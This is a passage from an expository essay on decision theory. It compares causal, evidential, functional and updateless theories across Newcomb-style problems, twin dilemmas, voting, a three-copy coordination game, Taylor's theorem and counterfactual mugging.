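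William MacAskill turned this separation into a general view in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He defines global expected utility theory as the view that the right act, disposition or anything else one can evaluate is the one that maximises expected utility. Its causal version, global CDT, judges acts and dispositions separately, each by what it causes. In a prisoner's dilemma, it can imply that defecting is the right act and that a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. MacAskill dislikes the phrase "rational irrationality" for such cases because it suggests that a single thing is both rational and irrational, whereas on his account the disposition to cooperate is rational and the act of cooperating is not.

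Gauthier's theory judges acts indirectly, by whether they fit the best disposition, while global CDT judges everything directly. In practice, the two views often produce the same behaviour. An agent who has made herself trustworthy will pay the driver, whichever theory is correct. The theories differ on a passenger who arrives at the cash machine and finds that her resolve is weaker than the driver thought. She should pay according to Gauthier's original theory, but keep the money according to global CDT.

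Greene defends one-boxing by comparing decision theory to a drug trial, in which an experimenter varies one thing and measures what follows. If the experimenter varies acts and holds the prediction fixed, taking both boxes always brings an extra $1,000. But if the experimenter instead varies the decision theories people use, early enough for the predictor to respond, people whose theory recommends one-boxing end up far richer. Greene finds it odd to think of rationality as a handicap. He suggests that once differences in ability, belief and luck are removed, the most rational people should be those who tend to do best.

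That is a good reason to want a certain decision theory, but Parfit's robbery shows why it doesn't determine what an act is worth. Greene excludes cases where someone rewards or punishes people for the theory they hold, as when a demon kills causal decision theorists. The driver and the robber respond only to what a person is likely to do, so Greene's restriction doesn't exclude their cases or resolve the disagreement with Parfit.

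Dispositions are also harder to change than acts. *Pragmatic FDT, and predictors as game theory*, a forum post from July 2026, notes that a human hitchhiker may be unable to appear fully trustworthy just by deciding to. She may be able to become genuinely willing to pay by concentrating on her gratitude to the driver. An agent who can do neither gains nothing from knowing which disposition is best.

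### Paying to be bound

An agent can reliably acquire a disposition by having someone enforce it. Simon Burgess and Eliezer Yudkowsky used this possibility to distinguish Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a causal reasoner who receives one offer that would bind her to take a single box, starting before the predictor makes the forecast, and another that would bind her not to smoke, starting before the cancer spreads.

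She should accept the first offer. With a 99% accurate predictor, it raises her expected payoff by $979,000, so she should be willing to pay up to that much for it. The second offer would take away the pleasure of smoking, which Yudkowsky and Soares value at $1,000, and would not affect her chance of cancer. She would need a payment of at least $1,000 to accept it.

Gibbard and Harper argued that nobody could consistently take one box and smoke, because in both problems something outside the agent's influence settles whether she gets the large benefit, and she then decides whether to take a small one. Burgess and Yudkowsky's comparison shows that the problems differ even by causal standards. A predictor examines the agent and responds to what she is disposed to do, whereas her plans have no effect on a lesion. CDT takes account of this difference as long as she can choose early enough to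 affect the prediction.

Yudkowsky and Soares want to extend the conclusion to agents who have made no binding commitment. They argue that if precommitting is rational, it should also be rational to behave predictably as if one had precommitted. Real commitments need foresight and can cost money, so it would be better to do without them.

Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, rejects that extension. He compares Newcomb's problem to the toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire will pay a person a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin causes only a day of illness. The money arrives before the time for drinking, and the person may keep it even if she doesn't drink. She has an excellent reason to form the intention but, by the afternoon, no reason to carry it out. Burgess thinks both problems show that one can have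 a reason to intend an act without having a reason to do it.

Burgess is more convincing on this step. The commitment is worth $979,000 because it changes the forecast, and taking one box later doesn't change it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a further premise, and they supply one, that a correct decision theory should recommend its own use. CDT doesn't meet this condition, since an agent following it would stop using it for future problems of this kind but keep using it for those already under way. Burgess and Joyce accept that rational agents can be inconsistent over time in this way. MacAskill similarly distinguishes a standard for judging acts from a procedure for choosing them, and remarks that learning that utilitarianism is true might make some people worse at producing good results.

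In Edward McClennen's theory of "resolute choice", an agent who sees in advance that a plan is best resolves to follow it, and later acts on that resolution without anyone enforcing it. But in the usual version of Newcomb's problem, she first hears about the prediction when she faces the boxes, so she has had no chance to make a resolution. Greene notes that McClennen's theory then recommends two-boxing. In 2010, Christopher Meacham replaced actual resolutions with the ones an agent would have made, which brings his theory close to updateless decision theory (UDT), in which agents choose whole policies.

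### Twins who were alike from the start

Judging a disposition by its causal effects works when the disposition comes before whatever responds to it. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, it may not come first. Suppose an agent learns on Monday that she will play on Wednesday against a copy of herself, and considers becoming a cooperator.

If an engineer copies her on Tuesday, the copy will inherit whatever disposition she adopts on Monday. Becoming a cooperator then causes both of them to cooperate, which gains her $999,000 compared with mutual defection. If the engineer instead copied her on Sunday and put the copy in a sealed room, nothing she does on Monday can influence it. Lewis's calculation for acts then applies to dispositions too, and becoming a defector is better by $1,000 however likely the copy is to cooperate.

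An agent's copy will probably reason as she does and adopt the same disposition, but she doesn't cause it to. In a causal diagram, the shared design has an arrow to each agent's disposition. When we suppose that one agent has a different disposition, we delete the arrow from the design to that disposition, and the other agent's disposition stays the same.

By Wednesday, it may be impossible to tell from the two agents when the engineer copied them. In either story they could be exactly alike, with the same information and payoffs. But a causal defence of dispositions supports cooperation only if the engineer made the copy after the agent adopted the disposition. Psychological twins who have always been alike are in the same position as the agent who was copied on Sunday.

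Global CDT doesn't avoid this result. MacAskill's reasons for being a cooperator are that a person may face repeated dilemmas, her past conduct may affect her later opportunities, and others may be able to tell what she is like. These are all ways for her character to influence other people, and none is available to twins who meet once and cannot communicate.

Predictions made long ago raise the same problem. If a predictor forecast the agent's choice from the state of the world before she was born, no disposition she adopts can affect the contents of the box. Fisher could move the critical point back before her birth, but the agent could not have shaped anything then. Greene accepts this limit. He says that an experiment on such a case would measure the effects of whatever generated the agent, not her rationality.

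### A theory of commitment

Some defenders of UDT and functional decision theory (FDT) have tried to keep the theories' recommendations while giving up the claim that each recommended act is rational in the ordinary sense. On 8 July 2026, Elias Schmied published *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*. LessWrong is the discussion forum where much of the work on these theories appeared. Schmied distinguishes decision theory, which studies which choices are rational, from commitment theory, which studies how people should bind their future selves, even to choices that will be irrational when the time comes.

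Schmied begins with a blackmail case in which a nearly perfect predictor threatens to publish an embarrassing secret unless the victim pays $100. Making the threat has a small downside for the predictor, so it threatens only people who would pay. Everyone agrees that it would be good to commit beforehand to refusing. Schmied suggests making one general commitment, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. This covers paying the driver in the hitchhiker case, and even taking the option that means certain death in MacAskill's Bomb case.

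The proposal makes it easier to see why a person might want to be such an agent, but does less to show that she would be right to follow through. A commenter objected that it gives up the word "rational" before anyone has ruled out a theory on which agents can always act rationally. Another reader thought Newcomb problems just show that the rational algorithm to choose doesn't output the rational act, a conflict like the one between act and rule utilitarianism. Schmied replied that defenders of FDT and UDT make the stranger claim that the apparently irrational act is correct, and that he agrees with them. He offers commitment theory as a way for the two sides to talk, and doesn't regard it as the final account.

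Commitment theory alone also does not explain cooperation between twins. Schmied told a commenter that cooperating with similar agents depends on which counterfactuals one uses, whereas cooperating with one's past or future self calls for commitment. An agent deciding what to commit to must still suppose that she makes each possible commitment and judge whether her twin's commitment would change with hers.

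### Imposing a theory on a whole population

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (June 2026), Sjölander takes the viewpoint of a policy-maker choosing which decision theory to spread to everyone through education or regulation, rather than that of an agent choosing its own disposition. A theory's score is the average utility people would get if the policy-maker made all of them follow it.

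Sjölander proves that CDT scores at least as well as EDT if people's beliefs are correct in the respects that their theory uses, and if a theory affects their utility only through the acts it recommends. Under the same assumptions, the best theory is what he calls personal decision theory, which has each agent maximise her own utility rather than the average for her population. If smoking is good for 60% of people and bad for 40%, everyone smokes under CDT as he defines it, but under personal decision theory each person does what suits her. He suspects that some causal decision theorists meant personal decision theory all along.

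The second assumption can fail in Newcomb's problem, because the theory a person follows may affect the prediction as well as her act. A predictor might notice its effects on her eye movements, body language or brain activity. Let *e* be the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing if everyone follows CDT, minus the probability of that forecast if everyone follows EDT. If the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing, then:

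Score of EDT − score of CDT = *e* × $1,000,000 − $1,000

EDT scores higher if *e* exceeds 0.001. The formula looks like the one for the shift, Δ, and has the same threshold, but Δ compares two suppositions about what one agent does, while *e* compares the forecasts that would follow from imposing two different theories on a population.

The two can differ even when the predictor has an excellent record. Suppose the predictor relies entirely on age, sex and education, which happen to be good guides to who takes one box. An evidentialist may then have a large Δ. But if the policy-maker changed everyone's decision theory, their age, sex and education would stay the same, and so would the forecasts. In that case, *e* is zero and CDT scores $1,000 higher. A predictor who reads brain activity might have the same record and an *e* close to 1, which would make EDT the better theory to impose. Sjölander's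 score therefore depends on how the predictor works, not only on how accurate the forecasts are.

Sjölander leaves interactions between agents to later work, but his approach clearly implies that if a policy-maker trains both twins to cooperate, the entire gain is an ordinary causal effect of that training. The policy-maker influences both rooms, and each twin gets $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. Neither twin can cause this gain alone, because changing her own disposition has no effect in the other room.

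## When no single act makes a difference: votes and group choices, from 1991

A voter in a large election is in much the same position as a twin in a sealed room, except that there are millions of other people whose choices she can't change. Almost no single vote alters the result, and yet the votes together decide it. Economists apply the difference-making test to this case through a rule usually credited to Anthony Downs, who discussed the problem in 1957. A person should vote only if

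*p* × *B* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability that her vote is decisive, *B* is what her side's victory is worth to her, and *C* is the cost of voting. If *p* is one in ten million, a trip that costs her $20 is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than $200 million to her. Dowding (2005), in *Is it Rational to Vote?*, adds that in a large electorate she may well be more likely to die on the way to the polls than to cast the decisive vote.

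The test gives an odd result even after the votes are counted. In *'Rationality' of voting in elections*, Yudkowsky imagines a regional election that Kodos wins over Kang by 50,833 votes to 50,220. Kodos would still win if any one of his votes were removed, so no voter made a difference. That makes it hard to say where the election result came from.

### Votes as evidence about other votes

The political scientist Robert Grafstein proposed an evidential account of voter turnout in 1991. Members of a political group have a lot in common, so one member's vote is evidence that the others are voting too, and the group is large enough to affect the result. According to Wikisum's *Grafstein*, a set of graduate students' notes on his article, he proves that these assumptions predict turnout at roughly the levels seen in real elections.

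Grafstein compares the voter to someone who wants to intercept a colleague on his way to work. He could take either of two routes, and since their tastes are nearly identical, she should wait on the route she would choose herself. Dowding thinks the analogy fails because her tastes help her guess where he is walking, but she can't get him to go for a walk by going for one herself, however alike they are. An evidentialist would agree that she can't. EDT doesn't require an act to cause the good result, so the objection just restates the causal view.

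The Wikisum notes raise an objection that defenders of EDT have to answer. Suppose a woman would rather stay at home but votes anyway because Grafstein's argument has persuaded her. Her wish to stay at home is evidence about people like her, but it is much less clear that her decision to override the wish is also evidence about them. This is the tickle defence from the smoking case, applied to voting. Grafstein wrote that people can't simply will themselves into being a different type of person, which makes it harder to see how his argument could give a reluctant voter a reason to vote. It could if similar people read the same argument and respond in the same way, but then the relevant group is much smaller than a political party.

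*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* (2024) extends the evidential argument to any good whose supply changes in steps. Factory farms, for example, don't cut production each time one customer gives up meat, so a single customer matters only near a threshold. The article's main example is a voter in New Jersey who cares about the public good. Forecasters expect the better candidate, Daisy, to win between 56% and 64% of the state's vote and put her chance of carrying it above 99%. One more vote there will almost certainly change nothing, so CDT implies that the voter should stay home. But whatever moves her to vote probably also moves people in swing states, where the result is uncertain. Daisy is therefore more likely to win the country given that this voter turns out than given that the voter stays home.

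Some evidence suggests that people's own choices are informative in this way. Psychologists have long known that people who do something tend to give higher estimates of how common it is than people who don't. Part of this is bias, but the article cites research in which people estimated the popularity of a response more accurately when researchers asked them what their own response would be.

Suppose one extra vote in a swing state has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election, an estimate the article calls optimistic. If the New Jersey voter's decision to vote is evidence of 500 extra votes for Daisy in such states, the chance of a different result is roughly one in 20,000.

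### Opponents who turn out too

Her vote may also be evidence of extra votes for Daisy's opponent, Donald. A plan for redistributive taxes could attract some voters and alarm others, so a reason that brings Daisy's supporters to the polls may bring Donald's as well. If her voting is evidence of 2,000 extra votes for Daisy and 1,500 for Donald, only the difference of 500 helps Daisy. If the two numbers are equal, her only remaining reason to vote is the chance that her own vote is decisive, so EDT gives her no more reason to vote than CDT does. If Donald's number is larger, EDT may imply that she should stay at home.

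*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* replies that the two effects are unlikely to cancel exactly, and that many collective problems have no organised opposition. Few people, for example, respond to a neighbour's vegetarianism by eating more meat. The reply works for such problems, but it does not settle which effect is larger in a polarised election. The article concedes that polarisation probably strengthens both correlations and that the overall effect is hard to judge.

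EDT can even recommend voting for the worse candidate. An undecided voter might choose more or less at random and find that she has always backed the loser. Given that record, her vote for Donald, the worse candidate, is evidence that Daisy will win. The article accepts this result but shows that it can't apply to most people. If one person in a group of ten always chooses differently from the other nine, each of those nine chooses the same way as eight others and differently from only one.

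### Deciding for a cohort

Yudkowsky supports voting on the basis of logical dependence. In logical decision theory, the family of views that includes FDT, an agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her reasoning wherever that reasoning occurs. In an election, she is in effect deciding whether a whole cohort of people who think as she does will vote. Yudkowsky says she should weigh the total burden of the cohort's voting against its consequences.

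Suppose 1,000 Kang supporters stayed at home for the same reasons. If they had all voted, they would have overturned Kodos's lead of 613. If each would have spent two hours on research and driving, and an hour is worth $20, voting would have cost them a total of $40,000. That is about 40 cents for each of the roughly 100,000 people who voted, which is a small price if Kang would have been a noticeably better governor.

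In a close election, a cohort of *n* people has about *n* times one person's chance of changing the result, but it also bears *n* times the cost. For a voter who cares about everyone's costs, the balance of benefit and cost is therefore about the same as for a single vote. The correlation strengthens her case for voting mainly when other members of the cohort are better placed than she is to change the result, as the New Jersey voter's counterparts in swing states are. It helps a selfish voter's case much more, because she counts only her own cost.

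Nobody has yet worked out exactly who belongs to a cohort, since no two voters reason in exactly the same way. Yudkowsky suggests that a person may belong to one cohort when she decides whether to vote and to a smaller one when she decides whom to vote for. Few people have heard of logical decision theory, so someone who votes because of it might belong to a tiny cohort. Or the theory might only remove an obstacle to her voting for the same reasons as everybody else.

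Yudkowsky expects EDT to give a weaker case for voting than logical decision theory does. By election day, a voter has seen how many people like her voted in the past and may have heard a friend announce a vote that morning, so her own vote gives her less new information about theirs. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* notes that more information can also strengthen a correlation, for example if polls reveal that other people are weighing the same considerations. Figures from earlier elections can't tell her how many people will turn out today, so some of the correlation should survive. Under EDT, how much survives depends on what she knows. Under logical decision theory, the votes of people like her still depend on her choice, even if she has already learned how some of them voted.

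### The causal case for voting

Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, argues that a public-spirited voter doesn't need any of these correlations. He replaces Downs's private benefit with the benefit to the whole public, so that voting is worthwhile if

½ × *B* × *d* > *c*

where *d* is the chance of casting a decisive vote and *c* is the cost of voting. The half is there because a decisive vote only makes or breaks a tie, and Barnett assumes that a tied election goes to either candidate with equal probability. If there are *N* citizens and the better candidate's victory is worth *b* to each of them on average, then *B* = *b* × *N*. It follows that voting is worthwhile whenever *b* is more than twice *c* and *d* is at least 1/*N*.

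The condition on *b* is often easy to meet. The US government collects about $10,000 per citizen in tax each year, so if one candidate would spend it 5% more efficiently, *b* is $500. The condition on *d* looks much harder, but Barnett derives it from modest assumptions. Take an election with one million other voters in which the underdog has at least a 10% chance:

1. When a favourite fails to win a majority, she comes within ten percentage points of her opponent at least half the time. There is therefore at least a 5% chance that she gets between 45% and 50% of the other votes.
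2. About 50,000 different vote totals fall in that range.
3. An exact tie is the closest of these totals to the forecast, so it should be at least as likely as any of the others.
4. The chance of a tie is therefore at least 0.05 / 50,000, or one in a million.

Historical results support the first step. Barnett found twelve upsets in US Senate races from 2010 to 2018, and in eleven of them the favourite lost by at most ten points.

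In general, if *u* is the probability of an upset, *d* is at least 10*u*/*N*. Substituting this into the formula gives

Expected public benefit of a vote ≥ ½ × *b* × *N* × 10*u*/*N* = 5 × *u* × *b*

The size of the electorate cancels out. With *b* at $500 and a 10% chance of an upset, a vote is worth at least $250 to the public. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan likewise conclude in *Voting as a rational choice* that for voters who care about other people, the expected utility of voting hardly depends on the number of voters.

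Earlier estimates were far lower. The philosopher Jason Brennan considered an election with 122,293,322 voters, a better candidate worth $33 billion to the public, and a 50.5% chance that any given person votes for her. He calculated that one vote for her was worth $4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰. Barnett argues that this figure is so small because Brennan treated each vote as an independent toss of a slightly biased coin. With so many tosses, the result is almost certain to land extremely close to 50.5%, which gives the underdog less than one chance in 10²⁶⁵². Real forecasts are much less reliable than that, and on Barnett's assumptions a vote in the same election is worth at least $134.92.

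Liron and Enoch (2023), in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker Than It May Seem*, question the third step, that a tie is at least as likely as any narrow defeat for the favourite. Suppose polls put Daisy at 52%, but the pollsters may have missed a group of voters who would bring her down to 48%. If they missed either the whole group or none of it, she is more likely to get 48% than exactly 50%. A terrorist attack just before the election, or a religious leader whose followers all vote as he instructs, could have a similar effect.

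Liron and Enoch don't estimate how often this happens, and Barnett's argument has some room for error. If an upset has a 30% chance, his bound on *d* is 3/*N*, so *d* still reaches 1/*N* even if a tie is only a third as likely as the average result between 45% and 50%. A voter for whom *b* is $500 and *c* is $20 breaks even when *d* is only 0.08/*N*. The objection therefore weakens Barnett's guarantee but does not much weaken the case for voting in a close election with high stakes. It would matter more if the voter were unsure which candidate was better, because a decisive vote might then do harm.

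Barnett's argument gives the voter in New Jersey little reason to vote. The chance of an upset there is less than 1%, and even a tie in the state would matter only if its electors decided the presidency. In a safe state, the case for voting depends largely on whether she may assume that other people's votes change with hers.

### Three copies and a shared pot

Barnett treats other people's votes as something to forecast. But other voters may be doing the same calculation, and the chance of being decisive depends on what they conclude. If they all stay home because the chance is tiny, a single vote would decide the election. Dowding credits Downs with noticing this circularity. A case with three agents is small enough to work out in full.

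Three copies of an agent sit in identical rooms and can't communicate. Each has a button that costs the group $1 to press, and the group gains $5 if at least two copies press. All three want to maximize the group's total.

| Copies that press | Group's total |
|---|---|
| 0 | $0 |
| 1 | −$1 |
| 2 | $3 |
| 3 | $2 |

The twin prisoner's dilemma depends on selfishness. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* notes that prisoners who cared about their combined payoff would cooperate even under CDT. The three copies have a problem even though they share a goal. If they are sure to act alike, they should all press, because $2 is better than nothing. But if one copy is certain that the other two will press, her own press lowers the total from $3 to $2, so under CDT she should not press.

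Now suppose each copy can randomise independently, pressing with the same probability *P*. The probability that exactly one presses is 3*P*(1 − *P*)², that exactly two press is 3*P*²(1 − *P*), and that all three press is *P*³. Weighting each total by its probability gives:

Expected total = −1 × 3*P*(1 − *P*)² + 3 × 3*P*²(1 − *P*) + 2 × *P*³ = −3*P* + 15*P*² − 10*P*³

The expected total is highest, at $2.162, when *P* ≈ 0.887. Randomising beats having everyone press because it sometimes produces the ideal result, in which exactly two press.

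A causal reasoner holds the other two copies at *P* and asks what her own press would change. It always costs $1, and it brings in $5 only if exactly one of the others presses, which has probability 2*P*(1 − *P*). So:

Gain from pressing = 10*P*(1 − *P*) − 1

At *P* ≈ 0.887, there is a 20% chance that exactly one of the others presses, so pressing is worth 0.2 × $5 = $1 to her on average, exactly what it costs. The expected total is $2.162 whether she presses or not. CDT therefore permits either choice, and so permits her to randomise as the best shared policy requires.

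| Shared probability of pressing | Expected total | Gain from one copy's pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | −$1 |
| 0.113 | −$0.162 | $0 |
| 0.5 | $1 | $1.50 |
| 0.887 | $2.162 | $0 |
| 1 | $2 | −$1 |

A choice is ratifiable if it still looks at least as good as any other once the agent is sure of making it. Pressing with probability 0.887 is ratifiable under CDT, but so is never pressing, because a lone press wastes $1 if the other two are certain not to press. The case for never pressing is firmer under CDT, since any departure from it makes things worse, whereas at 0.887 a copy has no reason to prefer that probability to another. Pressing with probability 0.113 is also ratifiable, even though it is the worst policy the copies could share.

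### Taylor's theorem

Jessica Taylor proved in 2016 that the best shared policy passes the causal test in a large class of problems. *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* describes an agent who moves through a series of situations and sees only her current observation, with no memory of earlier ones. Her policy gives each act a probability for each observation. Several situations can look the same to her, so she may not know which one she is in. The three rooms are an example, whether three copies occupy them or one forgetful agent visits them in turn.

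To apply CDT, she needs a probability for being in each situation. Taylor uses the self-indication assumption (SIA), which in this setting makes the probability of a situation proportional to how often she should expect to be in it under her current policy. The theorem says that if a policy has the highest expected utility of all, then every act *a* it might select after an observation *o* maximises

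Σ P(*s* | *o*) × Q(*s*, *a*)

The sum runs over the situations *s* in which she would observe *o*. Q(*s*, *a*) is the expected utility of doing *a* this once in *s* and following the policy on every other occasion. This supposition is causal because it changes one act and holds the behaviour of her other copies fixed.

The proof starts with the best policy and makes one act slightly more likely after some observation and another slightly less likely. If the change is small enough, its effect on expected utility is the sum of its separate effects on each occasion when the agent makes that observation. If that sum were positive, the original policy would not have been the best. In the button case, the slope of the expected total is −3 + 30*P* − 30*P*², which is three times one copy's gain from pressing. Where the expected total is highest, the slope is zero, so each copy's gain is zero too.

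The theorem also covers Neal's case of a predictor who runs a copy of the agent, where CDT recommends taking one box. The agent assigns probability one half to being the copy. Suppose her policy is to take one box. If she is the copy, taking one box rather than two adds $1,000,000 to the real agent's winnings, and if she is the real agent, it costs her $1,000. The average gain is $499,500.

The theorem assumes that the agent can randomise in any proportion. If the three copies can only press or not press, their best shared policy is to all press, but CDT rejects that policy once each copy is sure that the others will press. The theorem also assumes that the same utility function applies on every occasion. The twins in the prisoner's dilemma each care only about their own payoff, so the theorem gives them no causal reason to cooperate.

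Economists had found versions of the result earlier. Commenters on Taylor's post point to two 1997 papers about an absent-minded driver, one by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein and the other by Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry. McLennan (1998) used a similar fact to study voters who want the same outcome but have different information. If such a group decides well when everyone votes sincerely, it can also decide well in an equilibrium, where no voter could improve the outcome by changing her strategy alone.

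The converse of the theorem is false, because a ratifiable policy can be far from the best. Suppose a driver will come to two junctions that look identical, and at each she can't remember whether she has already passed one. Turning off at the first is worth 1, turning off at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2, so she should keep driving. But if she is sure that her policy is always to turn off, any junction she reaches must be the first, and if she drove on, she would turn off at the second and get 0 instead of 1. Under CDT, she should therefore turn off, and she can discover her mistake only by comparing whole policies instead of single turns.

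## Choosing a policy before the evidence comes in, from 2009

In August 2009, Wei Dai posted a theory on LessWrong in which an agent judges every choice by the beliefs she had before her observations. It later became known as updateless decision theory (UDT).

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, describes an AI whose decision algorithm, S, takes all the AI's memories and sensory data as input and returns an output. If S returned a different output on that input, every program that runs S on the same input would run differently, and so would any program that uses another algorithm whose outputs always match those of S. Dai counts both effects as consequences of the choice and treats the physical universe as a program that contains S. In the twin case, the universe runs S, or something equivalent to it, a second time in the twin's room, so updateless decision theory (UDT) includes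 logical dependence from the start.

In its simplest form, the rule has four steps:

1. List the programs that might describe the universe, with a prior probability for each and a utility for each way it could run.
2. For each possible output, suppose that S returns it on the present input, and estimate how every program would then run.
3. Average the utilities, weighting them by the prior probabilities and these estimates.
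4. Return the output with the highest average.

The second step requires the agent to judge what would follow mathematically from an output she may never produce. Dai assigned this job to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and admitted that handling uncertainty about mathematics was an open problem. Other researchers later tried to replace the intuition with formal proofs.

None of the four steps tells the agent to update, that is, to discard the cases that her observation has ruled out. But this does not mean that she ignores evidence, because her act can still depend on what she observes. Let *P(x)* be the prior probability of observing *x*, and let *V(x)* be the expected utility of a policy in the cases where she observes *x*. Then:

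Value of a policy = Σ P(x) × V(x)

In most problems, *V(x)* depends only on what she does after observing *x*. She can then choose the best act for each observation separately, which gives the same result as updating. The two methods can differ only when her payoff after one observation depends on what she would do after another.

Dai gives an ordinary example, in which an agent predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn of five red and five white balls. If the first ball is red, the best policy gives the next ball a 4/9 chance of being red, just as updating would. Her prediction after a red first ball affects her score only in cases where the first ball is red, so the other cases don't affect which prediction is best.

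### Why choosing act by act can fail

Dai's 2009 rule uses prior beliefs but chooses one output at a time, for the input the agent has received. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* calls this version UDT 1.0 and illustrates its weakness with a game. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers her a choice of $10 or $20. A simulation works out what she would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way. If the two choices differ, she gets nothing.

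Suppose she sees heads. Let *q* be the probability that she would have chosen $20 after tails, and suppose she doesn't expect *q* to change with her choice now. Choosing $20 is then worth 20*q*, and choosing $10 is worth 10(1 − *q*), so $20 is better only if *q* is more than one third. If *q* is 0.2, she expects $8 from choosing $10 and $4 from choosing $20. She chooses $10, and the same reasoning leads her to choose $10 after tails. Her low expectation of herself was correct, but because of it she gets $10 instead of the $20 she would have got by choosing $20 after either result.

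Comparing complete policies removes the problem:

| After heads | After tails | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | $10 |
| $10 | $20 | $0 |
| $20 | $10 | $0 |
| $20 | $20 | $20 |

UDT 1.0 can get the right answer if the agent expects her two choices to match, since choosing $20 then makes it likely that she would choose $20 in the other case too. But this expectation doesn't always help. In February 2010, Dai described a game for two identical agents who receive different inputs and must give different outputs to win. If each agent supposes that the other will give the same output as she does, neither can see how to win.

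Dai's solution, UDT1.1, was to choose the whole mapping from inputs to outputs first. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here *f* is a mapping from inputs to outputs, E is a way the world programs could run, and M(f, E) is the probability of E, supposing the agent implements *f*. The agent finds the mapping with the highest expected utility, and only then looks up the output for her actual input. In Dai's game, the best mapping might assign A to the first agent's input and B to the second's. Both agents do the same calculation before using their inputs, so they choose the same mapping and give different outputs. The reverse mapping would be equally good, but both agents break the tie in the same way.

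### Counterfactual mugging

The coordination games involve no sacrifice, but *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), posted five months before Dai's post, describes a harder case that does. A perfectly honest predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is now asking for the money. She had never heard of the game before and will never meet Omega again.

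Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. If she had known about the game in advance, she could have signed a contract that fined her $1,000 for refusing. Nesov rules this out by having her learn of the game only after the toss. He also stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so she can't justify paying by saying that quantum physics makes both results real. By paying, she gets "no real benefit from it, only counterfactual benefit".

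CDT and EDT both tell her to refuse after tails, although each would have approved of paying at some earlier time. LessWrong distinguishes three times at which someone might ask her to commit herself, assuming that Omega makes its prediction from a detailed scan:

| When she decides | CDT | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| After the scan, before she learns the result | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
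| After she learns that it was tails | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

CDT's recommendation changes once Omega has scanned her, because her choice can no longer affect the prediction. EDT's recommendation changes when she learns the result, because paying is no longer evidence that she will receive $10,000. The table covers the case where she is sure she isn't the simulation Omega uses to make its prediction. If she thinks she might be, CDT and EDT can also recommend paying.

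Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, an early relative of UDT, recommends refusing instead. According to an older version of LessWrong's article, both theories base the choice on what the agent would have committed herself to, but timeless decision theory lets her use everything she has observed so far.

### What differs, and in which cases

Suppose that the probability of heads is *h*, and let Δ be the amount by which the probability that Omega forecasts payment rises between supposing that she has the policy of refusing and supposing that she has the policy of paying. Then:

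**Value of paying − value of refusing = *h* × Δ × $10,000 − (1 − *h*) × $100**

With a perfect predictor and a fair coin, Δ is 1, *h* is 0.5 and the difference is $4,950. With an imperfect predictor, paying is still the better policy as long as Δ is more than 0.01. But if the agent updates on tails, *h* becomes 0 and refusing is better by $100, whatever Δ is.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the theorists disagree about Δ, which measures what changes with the agent's choice. Here they can all agree that Omega's forecast depends perfectly on the agent's policy and still disagree about whether she should pay, because they can differ over which results of the toss to count. A policy of paying makes a difference in both results, adding $10,000 after heads and taking away $100 after tails. The act of paying happens only after tails, where it just makes her $100 poorer.

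The difference-making test can be read as comparing outcomes across all the cases the agent once thought possible, or only across those that remain. UDT passes on the first reading, since its policies differ in value only where outcomes differ. Someone who insists on the second reading will say that the agent is giving money away.

### Should unrealised cases still count?

In *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, Wedgwood quotes Gandalf telling Frodo that people can decide only what to do with the time they are given. The objection to paying Omega applies the same idea. The agent knows that the coin landed tails, so she is not in the world where she receives $10,000, and a gain in that world can't compensate her for a loss in her own.

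One reply is that she should want to be someone who pays. If the coin had landed heads and Omega had told her that she missed $10,000 because she would have refused to pay, she would have regretted being someone who refuses. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, add that an agent who chooses policies can always imitate one who updates, because doing whatever looks best after each observation is itself a policy, but the reverse is not always possible.

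This shows that choosing a policy can't have a lower expected value before the toss. But the objector can accept that and ask why expectations from before the toss should govern a choice made after it. Parfit's distinction between a good disposition and a rational act applies here too. An agent who knows she will face many such predictors has good reason to become someone who pays, even if paying this one is irrational.

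According to LessWrong's entry on the problem, Yudkowsky has argued that most people would pay if Omega were a regular part of life. In that setting, people who pay gain an average of $4,950 per toss. This may explain why paying can seem attractive, but it doesn't show that a person should pay in a game played only once.

A symmetrical version gives more support to choosing by policy. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100 and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid after the other result. Someone who always pays gains $9,900 on every toss, and someone who always refuses gains nothing. However, an agent who expects to make the same choice after either result can pay for the sake of money she will really receive, without valuing unrealised outcomes. The game therefore supports treating the two choices as linked, but not counting gains in a world she knows is not actual.

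S. A. Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote about voting) also defends paying in an Oxford master's thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, but admits that he has no compelling argument for it in this case. He relies on an analogy with Parfit's hitchhiker, who also has to disregard what she has observed, in her case that she is already safe. But the hitchhiker who pays is alive because of her policy, while the agent who pays Omega is $100 poorer because of hers. Gauthier's revised test requires a plan to leave the agent better off than if she had never committed to it, so by that test the hitchhiker should pay and the agent facing Omega should not. A person can therefore accept the updateless answer for the hitchhiker without accepting it for Omega's demand.

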